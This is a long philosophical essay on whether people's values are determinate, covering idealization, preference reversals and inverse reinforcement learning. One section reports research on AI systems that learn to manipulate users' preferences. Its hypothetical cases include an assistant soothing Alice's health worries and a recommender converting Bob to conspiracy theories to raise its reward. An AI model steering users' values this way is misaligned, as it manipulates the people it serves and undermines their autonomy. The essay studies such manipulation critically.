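People who sign such documents may underestimate how much they will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported evidence of this in 2013 from studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. Forty-year-olds, for example, reported more change since they were thirty than thirty-year-olds expected by forty. In another study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current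 favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band they had loved ten years earlier. The researchers called this tendency to underestimate future change the *end of history illusion*.

Their method leaves room for doubt because the predictions and the reports came from different people, and the reports relied on memory, which may exaggerate change. For personality, the researchers could compare the predictions with results from a separate group who had taken a test twice, about ten years apart, and the measured changes were larger than the predicted ones. They had no such check for values. Mistakes in answering also make people seem to have changed when they retake a test, and people's predictions wouldn't account for those mistakes.

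Even a sensible forecaster could seem to have the illusion. Suppose each person's concern for tradition is equally likely to rise or fall by one point in ten years. The best single prediction is no change, but everyone will change by a point. Because the researchers counted the size of each change and ignored its direction, the predicted changes would look too small. Nora may have been right at 39 to have no idea which way her views would move, but she would have been wrong to infer that they would stay the same.

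### Systems that change the people they serve

Unlike a stroke or the birth of a child, an AI system can steer a person toward particular values, because it can learn which changes in the person earn it a better score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, which would leave her happy with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

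In their model, θₜ is the person's state of mind at time t, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change both the world and θ. Each θ has its own reward function, which scores actions as the person in that state of mind would, so the same action can score well under one θ and badly under another.

Bob, for instance, does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system shows him some, he will come to believe them and want more. His first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that adds up his reactions as they occur gains nothing from two exposures but gains 100 from three (−100 + 100 + 100). Converting him therefore maximizes its total score if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and can change permanently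 from one to the other. If the long-run average score available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the change.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. A system that considers only the next click may choose misleading headlines, although they lower the person's trust and her later scores. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

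| Objective | What the system aims for | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High scores from the person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | A high score from the person at the end | The objections of earlier selves count for nothing |
| Initial reward | A high score by the person's starting standards | It can block later changes of mind, or make the person miserable |
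| Natural shifts | High scores from the selves the person would have become without the system | It gives up on improving those selves and can still push people away from them |
| Constrained real-time reward | High scores at each moment, with no change to the person's natural development | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | A high score for the next step only | It can still favour clickbait |
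| Privileged reward | A high score by one chosen standard | Someone has to choose the standard |
| Unambiguous desirability | Results that no possible self rates below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The initial-reward objective fails even though a system that always uses a person's starting standards seems to have no reason to change him. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, who longs to be a poet even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet he hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still uses his original standards.

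The last objective in the table requires that, for every state of mind θ the person could come to have,

Expected score of the policy under θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under θ

A rule that lets either self object would protect Bob from conversion, because his present self would object, but it would also let a converted Bob block help that his present self wants. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives they consider either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple and invented, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. In these examples the system already knows how a person's preferences will change, so better measurement would not remove the difficulty.

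Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that systems cannot avoid influencing people and propose limits on how they do it. A system should not deepen conflicts between a person's immediate wants and longer-term commitments. The person should approve of the course of events when she looks back on it. The system should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. It should also limit how far it moves her preferences from where they would have been under a chosen baseline:

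d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T ≤ B, and every dₜ ≤ δ

Here dₜ is the distance at time t between her expected preferences with the system and those under the baseline. The baseline might be minimal interference or, for an educational system, a human tutor. B and δ are limits that someone has to set.

These limits would rule out some manipulation that the simpler objectives reward, but they also have weaknesses. A person judges the course of events by her final values, so a system could pass that test by changing them. The limit on distance treats good and bad changes alike. If a music teacher's software gave a student a lasting love of opera, the distance would add to the total every month, even after the lessons had stopped. Kanwal and Tran admit that preserving a person's existing course is inadequate if that course involves addiction or discrimination, and that deciding which changes are improvements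 requires further moral commitments.

### What makes a change legitimate

The model's structure cannot supply those commitments. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. If Bob dreaded joining a choir and then came to love it, his scores could be identical to those in the conspiracy case, but most people would still think better of the person who persuaded him to join than of whoever influenced him in the conspiracy case.

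Approval afterwards isn't enough to make a change legitimate, because the converted Bob approves too. Requiring approval beforehand would rule out the system that converts him, but also much that people are later glad of, including the boring father's happiness. It would also let the young Russian veto any later change in his political views, even one based on evidence he didn't have when he was young.

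How the change came about seems to matter more. Callard's student knows the class may change her, takes an active part and can leave. Bob does not know the system is choosing his videos because they will change him, and his new beliefs may keep him from finding out. It therefore seems reasonable to ask whether the person knew that someone was trying to change her, whether the influence relied on falsehoods, and whether she could stop it. Another useful test is whether she still accepts the change after learning how it happened and what the other party gained from it.

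These tests do not require that people change only through argument. Nora's children changed her through sleepless nights and affection, and she could hardly have undone the change after a month. But she knew that motherhood might change her, and nobody was steering her towards values that suited their own interests. If using a video app has gradually led her to prefer thirty-second clips to the films she used to watch, she may sincerely prefer the clips now. The app's designers could show her what she watched a year ago, explain how the app chose her clips, and let her turn off its recommendations for a month. If she then went back to the clips, there would be more reason to consider the preference her own.

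## Idealization: whether better-informed reflection leads to one set of values

Many philosophers propose that what a person really values is what she would want, or want her actual self to want, if she were fully informed and reasoned well. They would test everything a person wants in much the way that the app's designers could test Nora's taste for short clips. Idealization means replacing a person's actual attitudes with those she would have under better conditions.

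The proposal has two attractions. It allows for mistakes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. It also keeps a person's good tied to her own motives. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it had nothing to do with what moves her. But the proposal can resolve Nora's conflicts only if her ideal self would give one answer to each.

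### Four versions of the ideal self

Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him when he was four might lose his fear this way. Brandt wanted the procedure to use only facts and logic, so that nobody's value judgments could influence the result. He counted even a strange desire as rational if it survived.

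Peter Railton (1986) recast the ideal self as an adviser. He described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie might not want to drink anything, but he would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, objects that the adviser cannot want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for that person. If money is buried in Lonnie's garden and he has no way of finding out, it would be irrational for him to want to dig there. Shemmer concludes that the adviser can use only information that he could reliably convey.

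David Lewis (1989) held that to value something is to desire to desire it. He also held that something is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as we can. Nora would have to picture a year of dependence in detail and then ask whether she wanted to want such a life.

Michael Smith (1994) applied the idea to reasons for action, arguing that a person has a reason to do what a fully rational version of herself would want her to do in her actual circumstances. This version has no false beliefs, knows everything relevant and has desires that fit together. Smith later illustrated this with Watson's squash player. A perfectly self-controlled version of the player would cross the court to shake his opponent's hand, but he would want the actual player, who might hit the opponent, to stay away. Smith also expected all fully rational people to want the same things for the same circumstances.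 Nora's case requires only the weaker claim that different ways of idealizing *one* person should agree.

### When reflection settles a question

Let s be a person's present state of mind and R the set of admissible ways of reflecting from there. Let r(s) be the outlook she would reach by reflecting in way r. Then

The person's values settle that A ranks above B ⇔ for every r in R, r(s) ranks A above B

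How a person ranks A and B is an open question if some ways of reflecting put A first and others put B first, or if some way of reflecting never reaches a final answer. If every way of reflecting ends without ranking the two, then all of them have the same result, which is that A and B are unranked.

What counts as settled depends on which procedures R includes. If R includes hypnosis, almost nothing is settled. If R includes only one procedure, everything that procedure leads to is settled, even if the procedure is arbitrary.

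Even careful reasoning can end in different places. Suppose Nora accepts two principles. According to *dignity*, a life in which others wash and feed her would be beneath her. According to *duty*, she must stay alive for her children if she can. She also believes that no duty can require a person to live without dignity. A friend gives her two arguments:

1. Life on a ventilator would be undignified, so she has no duty to accept it.
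2. She has a duty to accept the ventilator, so life on it would not be undignified.

The first argument starts from dignity and gives her a reason to limit duty. The second starts from duty and gives her a reason to limit dignity. Whichever she hears first removes the premise of the other:

First argument, then second: {dignity, duty} → {dignity} → {dignity}, so she refuses the ventilator

Second argument, then first: {dignity, duty} → {duty} → {duty}, so she accepts it

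Both endpoints are stable. In each, Nora's principles are consistent, she has heard both arguments, and hearing them again would change nothing. She could reach either one without making a mistake about ventilators or her children.

A critic could say that she should consider both arguments before giving anything up. She would then need a rule for deciding which principle to give up. She might keep dignity if the rule favors the principle she feels surer of, but duty if it favors the one that fits better with her other convictions. Which rule is better depends partly on how far intuition deserves trust. If both rules are admissible and give different results, the question remains open.

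Order can affect real answers too. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a survey from 1950 in which 36 per cent of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be able to report freely from the United States. When interviewers first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union, 73 per cent agreed. The second group presumably felt bound to apply the principle they had just endorsed to both sides. But the first group answered before the comparison came up, and some of them might have changed their answers if given the chance. The survey shows that order affects quick answers, but it doesn't show that order affects the views people would hold at the end of reflection.

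### Many lives in one mind

A fully informed Nora would need to know what each life is like to know which she would prefer. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no single person could know all this. One of the lives might be that of an Amish woman who does not know what other lives are open to her. Someone who remembered living in Manhattan could not experience the Amish woman's life as she does.

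One possible repair is for the person to live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would still have a particular personality when she recalled them. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that people appreciate different lives through different traits and concerns, so there may be no single standpoint from which a person could appreciate them all. For example, a bold woman who used to be shy may remember her quiet evenings but fail to appreciate why they were a relief.

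Murphy (1999) compares this worry to a familiar complaint about John Rawls's theory of justice, that the imaginary people who choose its principles are too detached from any actual life to choose at all. In Sobel's version, people can value things as they do partly because of the limits that full information would remove.

A defender of idealization can require less than full information. Nora doesn't need to compare every possible life to decide about a ventilator. She could learn a good deal about the relevant ones from people who have lived them. This reply works for many practical questions, but somebody then has to decide which information is relevant, and a fact may seem irrelevant to Nora only because of the values she has now.

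### Presenting the facts, and obeying the result

Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can be presented in many ways, with different effects on what people want. A film of a nurse clearing a patient's airway and a film of the same patient at his daughter's wedding could both be accurate and vivid, so Brandt's requirement of vividness does not settle which one to use.

He could reply that Nora should see both. But the order and length of what she sees could affect her desire; a longer film of the wedding, for example, might leave her with a different one. A better reply is to treat every fair presentation as admissible and check whether her answer stays the same across all of them. Velleman's objection doesn't undermine an answer that stays the same, but if her answer changes, the facts alone don't determine what she should want.

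David Enoch raised a more basic objection in 2005. A person who wants to know the time should ask someone with good eyesight and a working watch, who is more likely to get it right because the time doesn't depend on what anybody thinks it is. But on these theories, nothing is valuable to Nora independently of her ideal self's attitudes, so her ideal self cannot be better at detecting what is valuable to her. Enoch asks why those attitudes should then count for more than her actual ones.

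Sobel replies that idealization helps a person respond to an option as it really is. Someone who would love pineapple may be indifferent to it because he has never tasted it and is responding to a guess about what it is like. This is a good reason to correct a person's understanding of her options, but a much weaker reason to make her calmer, cleverer or more imaginative, since a frightened person may know exactly what she is afraid of.

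### Choices that no fact dictates

In a 2021 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that nothing in the world determines the right way to idealize a person. He imagined a novel that contains no falsehoods and no bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it. She might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but afterward she would say that it had opened her eyes.

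The person's own attitudes may not settle which procedure to use, though letting them do so seems natural. She may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about everything else. Letting her attitudes choose would also give her opinions about reflection an authority that her other attitudes lack, and would leave no room for those opinions to be mistaken. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* makes a similar point about whether people show their true values when drunk. Someone has to decide that question, and will probably be sober when deciding it.

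Using her *ideal* attitudes to choose the procedure is circular, because those attitudes depend on which procedure is used. Requiring only that her ideal self approve of the process that produced her is not enough, since Bob also approved of his conversion to conspiracy theories after it happened.

Nora could instead idealize herself in small steps and approve each one before taking it. This would protect her from sudden conversions. But after the first step, a slightly different Nora would be giving the approval, and a hundred approved steps might leave her with values she would never have agreed to at the start.

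Carlsmith considered two replies. Different procedures might converge if they went on long enough, and even if they didn't, they might still agree on a great deal. For example, none of his plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he did. The convergence test can likewise settle that Nora shouldn't let her children go hungry for the sake of a video, while leaving the question about the ventilator open.

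Carlsmith concluded that a person sometimes has to create her values by choosing, because consulting a hypothetical self only gives her another fact to respond to. When a friend worried that his ideal self might be a villain, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self. On this view, people don't have to obey an ideal self whose values are alien to them. But if a person may reject any ideal self she dislikes, idealization can correct her values only when she accepts the correction.

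### Experiments that let people revise

Economists cannot study fully informed people, but they have shown people conflicts among their choices and let them reconsider. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted their choices between gambles to follow six consistency rules, or axioms. If participants selected a rule, it was used to make a choice for them that might determine their pay. They selected the six rules about 85 per cent of the time, and deliberately unappealing opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A", only about 10 per cent of the time.

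People who selected a rule later broke it about as often as people who didn't. In one example, a person picks a 20 per cent chance of $10 over both a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. When the $7 gamble is removed, she picks the $6 gamble over the $10 one. This breaks the rule that removing an option she didn't pick should not change her choice.

The researchers then showed people each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing:

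| What people did | Conflicts with the six rules (468) | Conflicts with the opposite rules (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

People who resolved a conflict usually kept the ordinary rule and changed their choices. The pattern was weaker in an online follow-up with 500 people, which tested only one of the six rules. People changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with the rule, and in the same share of conflicts with its opposite. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the ordinary rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If reflection drew everyone towards this rule, the more reflective people should have favoured it at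 least as strongly as the less reflective.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data to test whether people revised more readily towards each rule than towards its opposite. They found robust evidence of this for only two of the six rules: the rule about removing an unwanted option, and transitivity, which forbids circular preferences. They confirmed the result for the first rule in a new study of 451 people, though the effects were smaller. For some of the other four rules, there were only seven or eight cases of people breaking the opposite rule, so the data could hardly have shown a difference.

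Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, had 596 Cornell students make hypothetical retirement investments. The same investment appeared in several forms, for instance as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When students chose differently in two forms, the researchers asked whether that made sense and let them revise. They also asked about pairs of choices that already agreed, to see whether the question alone would prompt changes.

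The 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later revised 46 per cent of their inconsistent pairs to make them consistent, but changed only 1.9 per cent of the pairs that already agreed. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible by the end of the second session, and circular choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. When students revised, they moved on average towards the riskier investment. Using a statistical model, the researchers attribute this to fewer errors and find no clear change in the students' underlying attitude to risk.

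One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Students' later choices sometimes depended on whether they had first turned down a safe investment. This happened in 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. The students may have thought that what they had given up mattered.

### Consistent in more than one way

Benjamin and colleagues treat the revised choices as closer to what people would prefer under ideal conditions. Many revisions probably corrected mistakes, since students gave "I made a mistake when I first chose" as their reason 46 per cent of the time. But 38 per cent of the time they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count this as coming to understand a preference better, though a student could equally mean that she had formed a new one.

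Consistency cannot decide between these readings, because a person can usually become consistent in several ways. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the circle:

Reverse C over A: A, B, C

Reverse A over B: B, C, A

Reverse B over C: C, A, B

Each option comes first in one of the three rankings, and all three satisfy transitivity. Likewise, the person who switched between the $10 and $6 gambles could settle on either. Consistency rules exclude certain combinations of preferences, but they don't determine which preference to give up. A very cautious investor and a very bold one can both obey every rule in these experiments.

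A better test is whether the same person reaches the same choices when she reflects again. Benjamin and colleagues found that students' choices in the two sessions matched 68.1 per cent of the time before any revision and 72.2 per cent after it. Among students who saw the same sums of money both times, agreement rose from 72.5 to 77.7 per cent. Revision brought people a little closer to a single set of choices, but it removed far more of the conflict within a session than between sessions. Some of the remaining disagreement must be carelessness, and some students may have changed their minds between sessions. Finding out whether each student's reflection would keep leading to the same set of choices would take many more rounds, with the problems in different orders.

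The procedure also puts some pressure on participants. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), both main designs for such studies involve a degree of "education" or "preaching". Showing a person two choices side by side encourages her to treat the difference as a mistake.

### Correcting a person or replacing her

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization overlook how different its roles can be. One role is to remove errors. Suppose Nora refuses the ventilator because she thinks her children would have to give up their jobs to look after her, when in fact paid carers would do most of the work. Telling her this corrects a mistake by standards she already has. She can see why the fact matters and would be annoyed if her doctors had kept it from her.

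Another kind of idealization gives Nora a perfect memory, removes her fear and lets her experience a thousand other lives. The resulting adviser might find Nora's devotion to two particular children rather narrow, and might even think a life as limited as Nora's is barely worth living, as some people would think of their own lives after serious brain damage. Sobel raised this possibility in 1994. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind theories of this family is that the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. An adviser who has outgrown everything Nora cares about seems to violate this requirement.

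Many cases fall between these two. If Nora spent a month with people who depend on ventilators, she would correct some false beliefs and might also come to care about different things. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether she would have called the new information relevant beforehand, and whether she could explain her new view by something she already cared about. If she says she always wanted to be there for her children and now sees that she could be, she has corrected a mistake. If she says independence no longer means anything to her and can't say why, the month may have changed her values, for better or worse.

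If idealization only removes errors, the ideal self remains recognizably Nora, but it can resolve fewer of her conflicts. Her principles of dignity and duty don't rest on any false belief, so correcting her beliefs may leave both in place. A more ambitious idealization could remove one of them, but there are two ways to do that, and they lead to opposite instructions for her doctors.

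## Interpretation: whether all the facts about a person fix what the person values

Felix, a hypothetical man, eats dessert every night and says every morning that he wishes he hadn't. At least three explanations fit this behavior. Felix may want dessert more than anything he gives up for it, and be good at getting it. He may want to be healthy, but be bad at resisting what is in front of him. Or he may want above all to avoid dessert, but always do the opposite of what he wants.

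The third account fits every dessert Felix has eaten, though few people would believe it. It even fits his complaints, if he also wants to avoid complaining. Idealizing Felix would not show which account is right, because we would first have to decide which of his attitudes were mistakes.

### A goal and a way of pursuing it

Computer scientists meet the same problem when they try to infer people's goals from behaviour, a task they call inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things. The goal R gives every action in every situation a score. The decision procedure p turns a goal into conduct, and it includes all the person's biases and lapses. If π is a complete list of what the person would do in every situation, a goal and a procedure fit the person when

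p(R) = π

For any goal, some procedure would produce Felix's conduct, because a procedure can ignore the goal and do whatever π lists. His conduct is therefore compatible with a goal of collecting spoons. Watching him for longer would not rule this goal out, because π already covers everything he would ever do.

Some of this freedom is harmless. Doubling every score in a goal changes the numbers but not the ranking. Reversing every score matters a great deal. The Boltzmann formula, which treats choices as noisy readings of fixed values, shows how easily a reversal can hide:

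exp(β × EU) = exp((−β) × (−EU))

Someone who usually picks what is better for him will make the same choices, with the same probabilities, as someone with the opposite values who usually picks what is worse for him. Researchers who use the formula assume that β is positive, but they can't confirm this by observing choices.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the theorem's two authors, gives the example of a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. General relativity is simpler, but an engineer could use either theory because both make the same predictions. Choosing between accounts of a person's goals does have practical consequences. An assistant that accepted the first account of Felix would fill his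 freezer with ice cream, and one that accepted the third would empty it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes something out. They then consider three pairs that fit any person but explain nothing:

| Goal | Decision procedure |
|---|---|
| Every action scores 0 | Do what π lists, whatever the goal |
| Whatever π lists scores 1, anything else 0 | Pick the action with the highest score |
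| Whatever π lists scores −1, anything else 0 | Pick the action with the lowest score |

These pairs are provably simple because each can be built from the shortest program that generates a pair fitting Felix. Adding one short instruction, "apply the procedure to the goal", produces π, and a few more instructions turn π into any row of the table. If the added instructions take c bits, no row can be more than c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. Similarly, reversing both the goal and the procedure in a sensible account of Felix adds only a few bits, so the reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one.

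The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which these instructions are short, but someone could design a language that wrote the sensible account as a single 0. The result about reversal is also weaker than it may sound, because a common rule halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit. If reversing an account took ten bits, the sensible version would start out about a thousand times more probable.

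That advantage would not help against the pairs in the table if the sensible account is thousands of bits longer than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is much longer but do not prove it. A sensible account has to record how strongly each bias affects the person, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what he will pay for chocolate and for wine. It also reflects many disputed judgments about what counts as a bias. NIPS (2018), a leading machine-learning conference, published the report of one referee, who at first called a version of the assumption that the sensible account is much longer unjustified, but found the reply convincing.

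The same referee thought the simplicity result was the main new contribution. Everitt and colleagues had already proved in 2017 that an assistant with no idea how its information about a goal has been corrupted can't limit its losses much. Whatever it does, there is some possible goal under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any goal.

### From behaviour to everything else

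It is tempting to conclude that there is no fact about what Felix wants:

1. What Felix would do in every situation does not fix what he wants.
2. Nothing else about him bears on what he wants.
3. So nothing about him fixes what he wants.

The theorem supports the first premise, but the second needs a separate argument, because Felix also has feelings and a brain, and his words have meanings.

The sounds he makes when he speaks are already part of π. A listener learns more from his words only by understanding them, and understanding them raises a similar problem. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a companion who watches a ketch sail past and admires "that handsome yawl". Either the companion has mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he uses the word "yawl" differently. Different combinations of belief and meaning can produce the same remark, much as different combinations of goal and decision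 procedure can produce the same behavior.

Davidson called working out a stranger's beliefs and meanings from scratch *radical interpretation*. He thought an interpreter could do it only by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, which is the *principle of charity*. On the third account, Felix's complaints are true, but his acts don't make sense, because he defeats his own strongest wish every night.

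In a 1974 paper, David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what he believes, wants and means. Under Lewis's version of the principle of charity, interpreters attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires that someone with his history ought to have. Lewis later added that they should assume natural desires over contrived ones. For example, Karl presumably wants a long life whatever day he was born, rather than wanting a life that lasts an even number of weeks if he was born on a Monday and a long life otherwise. The goals in the table are similarly contrived.

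Daniel Dennett held that a person has whatever beliefs and desires let others predict his behavior by treating him as rational. The pairs in the table are useless for predicting Felix's behavior, because nobody can write them down without already knowing everything he would do. A reversed copy of a sensible account predicts just as well as the original, so only the requirement to treat Felix as rational rules it out.

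Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, and infer that people share "normative assumptions" which they did not learn from observation. Davidson would say that charity is part of what it means to have beliefs and desires, rather than an assumption that could be false, since a creature that nobody could interpret as largely rational would have no beliefs or desires. If he is right, the third account misuses the word "want". Otherwise it is still a poor explanation, but someone would have to say what would make it true.

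Felix's feelings also count against the third account. If dinner every evening meant facing what he most wanted to avoid, he would presumably dread it, but he looks forward to it. His feelings do not decide between the other two accounts, because his craving supports one and his regret supports the other.

Facts about people's brains could distinguish between those who behave identically but value different things. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who matches a very confident opponent's bet. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Examining whether she based her decision on the cards or on his confidence could show which motive she has.

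This works easily for a computer program whose author has labelled one quantity "probability of winning". Brains have no such labels, so to decide that a pattern of activity represents winning, a scientist has to see what causes it and what it leads to, and then interpret it. Facts about the brain therefore add evidence but don't remove the need for something like charity.

The second premise therefore looks false, at least if charity is part of how anyone should interpret a person. But charity can still leave open what a person values. Felix seems to value dessert more if an interpreter assumes that his acts make sense, but his health more if she assumes that his complaints are true. Her own view of sugar may influence which assumption she makes, just as observers' moral views influence what they assign to a person's true self. Dennett accepted that two good interpretations could differ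 substantially with no deeper fact to make one of them correct. Lewis was more hopeful. He thought that if two interpretations perfectly satisfied every known principle, this would only show that a principle was missing.

### Three ways to offer dessert

Some economists avoid looking for a goal behind a person's choices at all. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, count one option as better for a person than another only when that person's choices never conflict about it:

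x P* y ⇔ the person never chooses y when x is available, in any framing admitted as evidence

A framing here is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the economist treats as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the order of a list or the time of the choice.

Suppose a restaurant offers Felix fruit, cake and rice pudding in three framings, and that he chooses consistently within each:

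| Framing | Felix's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| He orders by phone in the morning | Fruit, cake, pudding |
| He reads a menu at the table | Cake, fruit, pudding |
| A waiter brings a trolley with the pudding at the front | Cake, pudding, fruit |

Only one ranking survives all three framings, which is that cake is better than pudding. Fruit loses to cake at the table, and to pudding when the trolley comes. If the economist excludes a framing, more rankings survive:

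Without the trolley: cake over pudding, fruit over pudding

Without the morning call: cake over pudding, cake over fruit

With the morning call alone: fruit over cake, cake over pudding, fruit over pudding

P* cannot contain a cycle if the evidence includes a choice from all the options together. If x beat y, y beat z and z beat x, Felix could choose nothing from the three, because each would lose to another available option. But P* can leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose he picks x over y, y over z and z over x, but picks x when all three are on offer. Then x beats y and y beats z, but x and z are unranked because he has chosen each of them when the other was available.

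The relation also never ranks an available alternative above what Felix chose in an admitted framing. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion with this property leaves at least as many pairs unranked. But the relation may give an assistant very little guidance. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if an economist admitted every conceivable situation, choices might conflict so often that they would give almost none.

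### Which framing to exclude

Some exclusions are easy to defend. If Felix picked the pudding because a misprinted menu called it lemon tart, that choice is poor evidence. It is harder to decide between his morning call and his choice at the table. One economist may trust the call because nothing tempting is nearby, and another may trust the choice at the table because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel describe this disagreement and conclude that "choice patterns alone" cannot resolve it. Whoever excludes the evening choices is making a value judgment that calm distance shows what is good for Felix better than appetite does.

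Even calling something a framing can involve such a judgment. The smell of the trolley might be a distraction, or it might be part of what makes the cake worth having. An economist could describe the options so finely that "cake from a trolley" and "cake from a menu" counted as different options. Felix would then never contradict himself, but we could infer nothing from his choice in one setting about his choice in any other.

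*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reports that Bernheim and Rangel suggest dropping "suspect" situations, in which something impaired the person's attention, reasoning or ability to carry out a decision. This gives more guidance, but it requires a standard for what Felix would do if he were unimpaired.

### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues mainly criticize *preference purification*, which tries to work out what people would choose if they made no errors of reasoning. They argue that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Economists can describe the distortions in detail, but they assume the inner agent exists without having found it, and they give no psychological explanation of how it would form consistent preferences.

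Their example is Joe, who takes either cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They compare him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and his intelligence may not settle how. If he can't decide by reasoning and feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So Joe may not be making a mistake when his choice depends on the display.

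Perhaps SuperReasoner ought to settle on one ranking for consistency. But he might have to invent one, and it would be strange to say that Joe had held that ranking all along.

People can make mistakes even if the objection is right. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made one, because the person would almost certainly rather pay less. A defender of purification also need not believe in an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the idea behind purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons.

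*The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) likewise suggests treating purified preferences as those a person *ought* to have, given everything they care about. Thoma grants that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but argues that purification would still fail. A requirement to rank fruit and cake does not determine which Felix should put first, and his existing desires may not determine it either. Until he settles the matter, his interests are indeterminate within a certain range. He may also settle on a ranking for practical purposes while his desires remain as vague as before.

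Thoma warns that economists may fill such gaps with their own values. Policymakers often treat buying a sugary snack at a checkout as a mistake, though the buyer's desires may be compatible with ranking either the snack or a healthier option first. There may be good reasons to favour health, but a policy that does so no longer simply helps people get what they want.

### Where the interpretations agree

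These arguments support the interpretation position, which lies between the view that a person has a complete hidden ranking of values and the view that there are no facts about what a person values more. On this position, there is such a fact when the best interpretations of the person agree, and no fact when they disagree. The best interpretations, called *admissible*, must satisfy charity and fit the person's acts, words, feelings and history about as well as any rival.

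Bernheim and Rangel's relation has a similar structure, with framings in place of interpretations, and Thoma cites it as a framework that allows for gaps. But conflicting choices do not always mean a gap. If Felix took the pudding from the trolley only because he thought it was cake, that choice could count as a slip under every admissible interpretation. Consistent choices can also be misleading evidence of what he values. If every restaurant he visited hid the fruit on the last page of the menu, he might order cake each time and still care more about his health.

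The view depends heavily on which accounts count as admissible. If an account only had to fit π to be admissible, the reversed accounts would be admissible too, and no ranking would remain. If an interpreter admitted only her favourite account, there would be no gaps. Charity rules out the first extreme, but charity has no sharp boundary, so it may sometimes be unclear whether there is a gap.

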